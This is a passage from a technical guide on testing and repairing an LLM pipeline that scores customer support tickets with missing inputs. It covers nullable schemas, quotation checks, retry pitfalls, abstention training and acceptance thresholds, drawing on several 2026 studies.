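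He and colleagues include a fault in their test only after showing that an agent could find the correct information before it needs to use it. They then check whether the agent in each run found it in time. In the 101 runs where the agent relied on a false success message, the correction appeared before first use in 17, afterwards in 27 and never in 57. Only those 17 runs show an agent relying on the false message despite evidence against it.

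The ticket tester should therefore run two versions of the missing-transcript test. In the first, the transcript arrives after three minutes, and the pipeline passes if it waits or tries again and then gives the ticket a 9. In the second, the recording doesn't exist, and the pipeline passes if it refers the ticket to a person. The recovery rate should include only results from the first version.

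### Errors when nothing is missing

A pipeline can also corrupt values that it received intact. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (Hoang, ICML 2026) measured this in software based on a working travel agent. The model received a complete list of flights and only had to present it. The study ran each of 50 queries in four ways, for 200 trials, and compared each displayed value with the original data.

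In the three formats where the model rewrote the list, 11% to 13% of the values were corrupted on average, with faults such as wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows. On the longest lists, one format silently cut rows, another lost its connection, and the third, which used an enforced schema, finished but took 1.5 times as long. In the fourth condition, software sent the flight data to the user without passing it through the model, so every value was correct by design.

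Without a complete-input control, a tester could blame errors like these on missing data. Suppose 14% of the product versions stored with tickets are wrong when the transcript is missing, and 12% are wrong when the ticket is complete. Removing the transcript then accounts for only 2 percentage points, so better handling of missing transcripts would not fix most of the errors. The control should include the longest tickets, since the failures on the longest lists were not visible in Hoang's averages.

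## Changing the pipeline and testing it again

Once the tests show where the ticket scorer fails, the company can repair the pipeline at seven points. The table lists them in the order a record reaches them. A repair is marked "Measured" if a published experiment reports the effect of a similar one. The other repairs are engineering advice.

| Repair | Failure it addresses | Cost | New failure it can cause | Evidence |
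|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that fields are present | The model scores a record that has nothing to score | A rule for each field | Tickets stop over a field they didn't need | Advice |
| Copy known values in code | The model alters or drops values it received | Sorting fields into copied and judged | Code copies a wrong input value faithfully | Measured, on a small scale |
| State which fields are absent | Silent absence | A longer prompt | The scorer abstains although the other fields suffice | Measured, with mixed results |
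| Permit an escape value with a reason | The form has no honest answer | Later programs must handle null | Abstention on complete tickets | Measured |
| Require a source passage | Values without support | Longer output | A true quotation attached to a wrong value | Measured, together with the next repair |
| Check the passage in code | Invented quotations | Matching rules to maintain | Code deletes correct values with careless quotations | Measured |
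| Refer the rest to a person | Cases that nothing else resolves | Reviewers' time | Urgent tickets wait in a full queue | Advice |

### Before the model runs

If a ticket has neither a message nor a transcript, no model can score it, so code should send it straight to a person. If the phone system logged a call but there is no transcript, the code should wait and look again. Most other tickets have to go to the model, because simple code can't tell whether a message states the problem. When the code checks for missing data, it should count an empty string, the word "None" and "[inaudible]" as missing, as well as null, and follow the written rule for each field.

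Code should also copy any value that the record already contains. Microsoft's shift-log prototype originally gave a model the whole log and asked for the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. The engineers then checked each output field and found that over half the values were already in the log, including times, severity levels and the operators' own descriptions. In the rebuilt version, code copies those values and the model makes only the judgments, such as which section an entry belongs in. If the model returns its own version of a copied field, the code keeps the original and logs the difference.

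The rebuild raised the share of summaries that satisfied the schema from 0% to 47%. The share rose to 73% and then 100% after the engineers made the code fill empty sections with an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing. The 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the check only tests whether each section has content, and these entries pass. The account also mentions no logs other than the 15 synthetic ones that exposed the faults. The accuracy of the copied fields is more certain because it follows from how the code works.

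For the ticket, code can copy the account type, the number of earlier contacts and the product version into the final record. This preserves bad values as well as good ones, so if a failed status query has already become `"outage": false`, the code will copy that value too.

The prompt should then label each gap and include an instruction for handling it, for example: "Call transcript unavailable: upload failed. Return null for urgency and sentiment unless the message states the problem." A label alone may change almost nothing, as the coronary-care experiment showed. The "unless" clause is meant to keep the model from returning null when the message contains enough information to answer.

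### A schema that permits null

In PhantomFill, an instruction not to guess usually failed when the required fields had no allowed value for missing information. Allowing such a value can have a large effect. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 105 documents that contained nothing to extract, such as emails without a request, using a schema that required at least one list entry. When software enforced the schema, 82.4% of the outputs contained a false item. When the prompt and the schema also allowed "N/A", this fell to 30.0%, slightly below the 34.9% for a schema with no minimum.

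The escape value worked less well when the schema required three or five entries and the document had fewer. With it, the share of lists with too many entries fell from 90.1% to 51.0%. The simplest fix is to remove the minimum. Usman suggests another easy fix, a program that searches schemas for required fixed-list fields without an escape value.

The old ticket schema required an urgency, a sentiment and a reason, and permitted null for none of them. The repaired schema is:

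```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "evidence": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "field": { "type": "string",
                     "enum": ["message", "call_transcript"] },
          "quote": { "type": "string" }
        },
        "required": ["field", "quote"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    },
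    "urgency":     { "type": ["integer", "null"],
                     "minimum": 1, "maximum": 10 },
    "sentiment":   { "type": ["string", "null"],
                     "enum": ["positive", "neutral", "negative", null] },
    "null_reason": { "type": ["string", "null"],
                     "enum": ["message_missing", "transcript_missing",
                              "outage_unknown", "unclear", null] },
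    "reason":      { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["evidence", "urgency", "sentiment", "null_reason", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The evidence list has no minimum length, so the model can leave it empty. It comes first so that the model writes its quotations before it chooses a score, an order that is sensible but untested. The reason for a null comes from a fixed list so that code can check it. If the scorer returns "transcript_missing" for a ticket that has a transcript, code can flag a probable over-abstention without a judge. The schema doesn't force the model to give a reason with every null, so code also has to check that a reason is present.

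### Matching values to their source

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe software that looks for each extracted value in the original document. It tries an exact match, a close match, and a search near an expected label, such as "Total:" on an invoice. The label helps because the same number can appear in a document for several reasons. The software also compares values with each other, for example by adding up the items on an invoice. The paper comes from a vendor, FlowX.AI, and the figures in its example are illustrative, so it describes a design but does not measure its effect.

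In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such checks. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus, read the records of a vibration test and filled in 76 fields, giving a quotation for each value. Code deleted a value if its quotation wasn't in the records or didn't fit the value. Each model read five versions of the records. Precision after the check was 1.0 in nine of the ten cases and 0.995 in the other.

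However, 53 of the 61 values the code deleted were correct. The code deleted them because the models had abbreviated their quotations or quoted too little. Recall fell as low as 0.893 for DeepSeek and 0.915 for Qwen-plus. The precision is also a little optimistic, because the researchers finished some of the rules after looking at the models' errors.

A pipeline can save correct values by accepting quotations that nearly match the source. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) tried several thresholds for the similarity between a quotation and its source. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 70% reduced the hallucination rate from 7.7% to 6.1%, but this shows only that the check accepted more quotations, not that the model hallucinated less. Even 80% is too loose for a support ticket, because a common measure of text similarity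 rates "We can wait until Monday" as 96% similar to "We can't wait until Monday".

It is safer to list the variations the code may accept. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that collects solar-cell data from papers. Its code accepts an efficiency of 21.3% if the paper contains "21.3", "21.30", "21%" or "0.213". Wu and colleagues later allowed quotations with an ellipsis if every fragment appeared in the records in the right order.

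### Why a quotation can't validate urgency

Code can check a product version such as "4.2" by searching the ticket for it, but it can't check an urgency score this way because the score isn't written in the ticket. If code searched for an urgency of 3, it would find "earlier_contacts": 3 and accept the score. Requiring the scorer to quote the ticket doesn't solve this, because it could attach a genuine quotation such as "I rang this morning about the export" to a 2 or a 9.

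Code can check the facts behind a score. If the scorer claims that staff will go unpaid after five o'clock, code can look for a supporting passage in the input, and it won't find one if the transcript is missing. Whether an unpaid payroll deserves a 9 or a 7 depends on the company's priorities, so the tester can check that only by comparing the scorer's results with experienced agents' scores on complete tickets.

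Even for plain facts, a quoted passage must entail the extracted value as well as appear in the source. *BatteryLake* (2026), which describes a system for extracting battery data, checks for both. In Wu and colleagues' records, 65 g was the limit on how strongly the structure could respond, but Qwen-plus also entered it as the threshold for aborting the test. The general check accepted this entry because the quoted sentence was in the source and contained the number. Only a special rule that looked for wording about aborting removed it.

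A source check also accepts text that appears in the source but is the wrong kind. In one of Barali and Paudel's examples, a model had to list at least three requests from an email that contained one, and it listed "Thanks, Alan" as the last one. When the schema in the prompt stated a minimum, about 47% of all the extra entries would have passed a source check.

Checking quotations also can't reveal what a model leaves out. When Wu and colleagues deliberately removed one axis of the vibration test from an output, the remaining values still had correct quotations. The omission was detectable only by comparing the output with the other model's. Comparing outputs is less useful for sentiment, because two models may both infer "negative" from three earlier contacts.

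Răduță and colleagues argue that the share of errors that escape a layered system is the product of the shares that each layer misses. That is true only if each layer's misses are independent of the others'. For example, the schema check and the source check both miss the error in "Thanks, Alan", because the text satisfies the schema and matches the source.

### When a retry asks for an invention

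A retry with an error message works when the model has produced the right value in the wrong form. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, tested three small models on 320 clinical scenarios. With up to three retries, the share of outputs that satisfied the schema rose from 89.0% to 99.0%. Most of the errors were in notation, such as "BD" (twice a day) where the schema required the equivalent "BID".

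The same schema also shows how a retry can go wrong. It has flags for whether someone has checked for allergies and drug interactions, and it accepts only "true". A model that correctly returns "false" gets an error, and the easiest way to clear the error is to return "true" even though nobody made the check. Shen didn't assess clinical correctness, so we can't tell from the 99.0% whether this happened. One output that stayed invalid gave a dose in mg/kg/hour, which wasn't on the list of units. Changing the unit to "mg" would have satisfied the schema but changed the dose.

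To measure this pressure, Barali and Paudel sent back only the validation error, once, when a model returned fewer list entries than the schema's minimum. Of the lists sent back to Qwen3.5-9B, 10.0% had more entries than the document supported before the retry, and 69.0% did afterwards. For Kimi K3, the share rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. They didn't test an error message that also said a shorter list was acceptable.

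Error messages can mislead even when a repair is possible. In Verma's retry loops, 354 of 1,101 messages reported only a parsing error, although the JSON inside the output's code markers also broke the schema. Nearly all of these involved Claude Haiku 4.5. Verma suggests removing the markers before writing the error message, but didn't test whether that helps.

For the ticket scorer, broken JSON or "Negative" with a capital letter justifies calling the model again. A null doesn't, but it may justify trying to fetch the transcript again.

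A failed quotation is an intermediate case because the value may still be right. Wu and colleagues asked the model once more about only the affected fields, and supplied only the relevant part of the records. In one case, Qwen-plus had labelled accelerations in m/s² as g, which made every level 9.81 times too high. The second request produced the correct values because the records contained them. The ticket scorer's second request should repeat that the model may return null.

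### The payroll ticket in both versions

In the old pipeline, the code puts the null transcript into the prompt without comment. The scorer has to choose a number and a mood, and might return:

```json
{
  "urgency": 4,
  "sentiment": "neutral",
  "reason": "Customer called with a routine question about exports."
}
```

The output satisfies the schema, the ticket joins the routine queue, and five o'clock passes.

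In the repaired pipeline, code finds a logged call without a transcript, waits, and learns that the upload has failed. It copies the known fields into the final record and adds the notice to the prompt. The correct output is now possible:

```json
{
  "evidence": [
    { "field": "message",
      "quote": "I rang this morning about the export." }
  ],
  "urgency": null,
  "sentiment": null,
  "null_reason": "transcript_missing",
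  "reason": "Customer wants a call back about an export. Details unknown."
}
```

Code confirms that the quotation is in the message and that the transcript is missing. Because the urgency is null, the ticket goes to a reviewer, who calls the customer, learns about the payroll and enters an urgency of 9.

The reviewer should see the gap and the evidence together. *EviStreams* (2026) describes a similar display for medical research that lets a reviewer open any extracted value to see its exact quotation and page. For the ticket, the customer's phone number and the time of the call matter just as much.

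The number of referrals depends on how the checks are combined. Wu and colleagues compared two policies on 23 correct outputs. The first rejected a value if either the quotation check or the comparison between models failed, and it stopped four of the 23. The second relied mainly on agreement between the models and stopped none. Both policies stopped all 16 errors that the researchers had planted in values the analysis used. These results come from one set of test records, so they may not apply to support tickets.

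### Training a model to abstain or ask

Some models ignore escape values. A company can replace such a model or train it further, and recent experiments show what training can achieve. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, took mathematics problems and removed a fact needed for the answer. They trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses more than others:

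| Response to a problem with a missing fact | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the fact | 1.0 |
| Gives a formula with the fact as a variable | 0.6 |
| Declines to answer | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 |
| Invents the fact silently | −1.0 |

About 30% of the training problems lacked a fact. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The behaviour score rates responses to new problems with missing facts, and GSM8K is a set of ordinary school mathematics problems.

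| Training | Behaviour score | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.81 | 83.69% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 8.66 | 93.85% |
| Reward for correct answers and "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.02% |
| The method of Tong and colleagues | 51.73 | 91.50% |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model better at mathematics and much worse at handling missing facts. Adding a reward for "I don't know" reversed this but lowered accuracy on complete problems by nearly six points. The more detailed rewards lowered it by 2.35 points. Raising the share of problems with missing facts to 50% improved behaviour scores but reduced accuracy. The figures don't show how much of the lost accuracy came from unnecessary abstention.

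The behaviour score somewhat favours this method, because the score and the reward use the same categories. Those categories also fit the ticket scorer badly. Asking a question gets the highest reward, but a pipeline may have nobody to answer it. The reward penalises stating an assumption, even though the company's rule for a missing account type requires it.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to decline first and then to name the missing information or ask for it, which is closer to returning a null with a reason. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a reward that encourages a model to stop reasoning once it has detected that information is missing.

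*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) explains why such training can make a model abstain too often. The model earns a reward directly by declining, but to earn one by answering, it must both accept the question and get it right. The paper proposes adding irrelevant material to some answerable cases so that the model learns to answer from untidy evidence. For the ticket scorer, such a case could be a message that states the payroll deadline in the middle of a long email thread.

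According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), earlier studies found that models trained to abstain on one subject often don't abstain on others, and that later fine-tuning can erode the behavior. A model that learns to abstain on mathematics problems may therefore fail to do so on support tickets. Changing the schema takes fewer resources than training and is easier to reverse, so it should come first.

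### Setting the acceptance limits

We can set the limits using the earlier losses (20 for a missed urgent ticket, 0.5 for a review). Suppose 1,000 tickets arrive each day, and 30 of them have no transcript and a message that only asks for a call back. If each of the 30 has a 10% chance of being urgent, the average loss from an invented low score is 1.5 higher than the loss from a review. Each unnecessary review of one of the other 970 tickets adds a loss of 0.5.

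The table assumes that every invented score is low, that unreadable outputs go to a reviewer, and that the scorer makes no other errors.

| Scorer | Fabrication, 30 incomplete tickets | Over-abstention, 970 other tickets | Waste per day | Reviews per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 65% | 3% | 44 | 40 |
| Repaired | 3% | 2% | 11 | 49 |
| Never abstains | 100% | 0% | 45 | 0 |
| Always returns null | 0% | 100% | 485 | 1,000 |

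The scorer that always returns null makes no errors on the 30 incomplete tickets, but it would waste 11 times as much as the current scorer and send 1,000 tickets to reviewers who can handle 50. A limit on over-abstention ensures that this scorer fails the test, as it should. *BatteryLake* includes the same safeguard in its stated aim of filling as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among filled fields below a bound.

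The reviewers' capacity sets the limit for urgency. The 30 necessary reviews leave room for 20 unnecessary ones, about 2% of the other 970 tickets. The remaining limits are the company's choices:

| Output field | Fabrication without evidence | Over-abstention with evidence | Format violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Sentiment | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| Reason | 5% | Not applicable | 1% |

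The limit on over-abstention is looser for sentiment because a null sentiment value doesn't send the ticket to a reviewer. A repair has to meet every limit, and the tester should apply the limits separately for each missing input field. Otherwise, good results on tickets missing the product version could hide bad results on tickets missing the transcript.

To be 95% confident that the true fabrication rate is below 3%, the tester needs about 100 tickets if none leads to a fabrication, or about 160 if one does.

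A new version also has to meet the target, not just improve on the old version. In the example by Răduță and colleagues, an insurer's target for correctness is 0.90. A new version raises correctness from 0.72 to 0.88, a statistically significant improvement, and goes into use although it still misses the target. The figures are illustrative, but a real company could easily make the same mistake.

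The final test needs tickets that nobody used while making the repairs. Wu and colleagues found a rounding fault on a version of the records they had reserved for testing. They fixed the fault and disclosed this, but they could no longer use that version as a fresh test of the fix. Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, recommends changing the reserved cases regularly and turning every failure in use into a permanent test, but does not measure the effect of doing so. The permanent tests show whether an old fault has returned, but they cannot replace fresh tickets.

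The company should repeat the acceptance test after any change of model, prompt or schema. It should also run the test on a schedule, because a vendor can change the model behind a name. Both model names that Wu and colleagues used were aliases without a fixed version. Even on the same day and at temperature 0, Qwen-plus gave different values for one or two of the 76 fields when it received the same request again.

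### Monitoring missing fields and nulls

The company can first run a new version on a small share of the tickets. Răduță and colleagues suggest starting with 10% and switching back to the old version automatically if the results get worse. After that, the company should track how often each input field is missing and how often the scorer returns null with and without that field.

| Change | Likely cause |
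|---|---|
| Missing transcripts rise from 3% to 40% of tickets | A transcription fault or a renamed field |
| Missing transcripts fall to exactly zero | Code has begun to replace gaps with a default value |
| Nulls fall from 97% to 30% on tickets that should get one | The scorer has started to fill the gaps |
| Nulls rise from 2% to 15% on complete tickets | Over-abstention, or a false notice in the prompt |

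The overall null rate may not show these changes. Suppose the share of tickets that should get a null rises from 3% to 10%, while the scorer's null rate on those tickets falls from 97% to 30%. About 3% of all tickets still get a correct null, but the share that get an invented score rises from about 0.1% to 7%.

Null rates also can't show whether a filled value is correct. Each week, somebody should read a random sample of tickets that got a score without a transcript and check whether the message supports the score.
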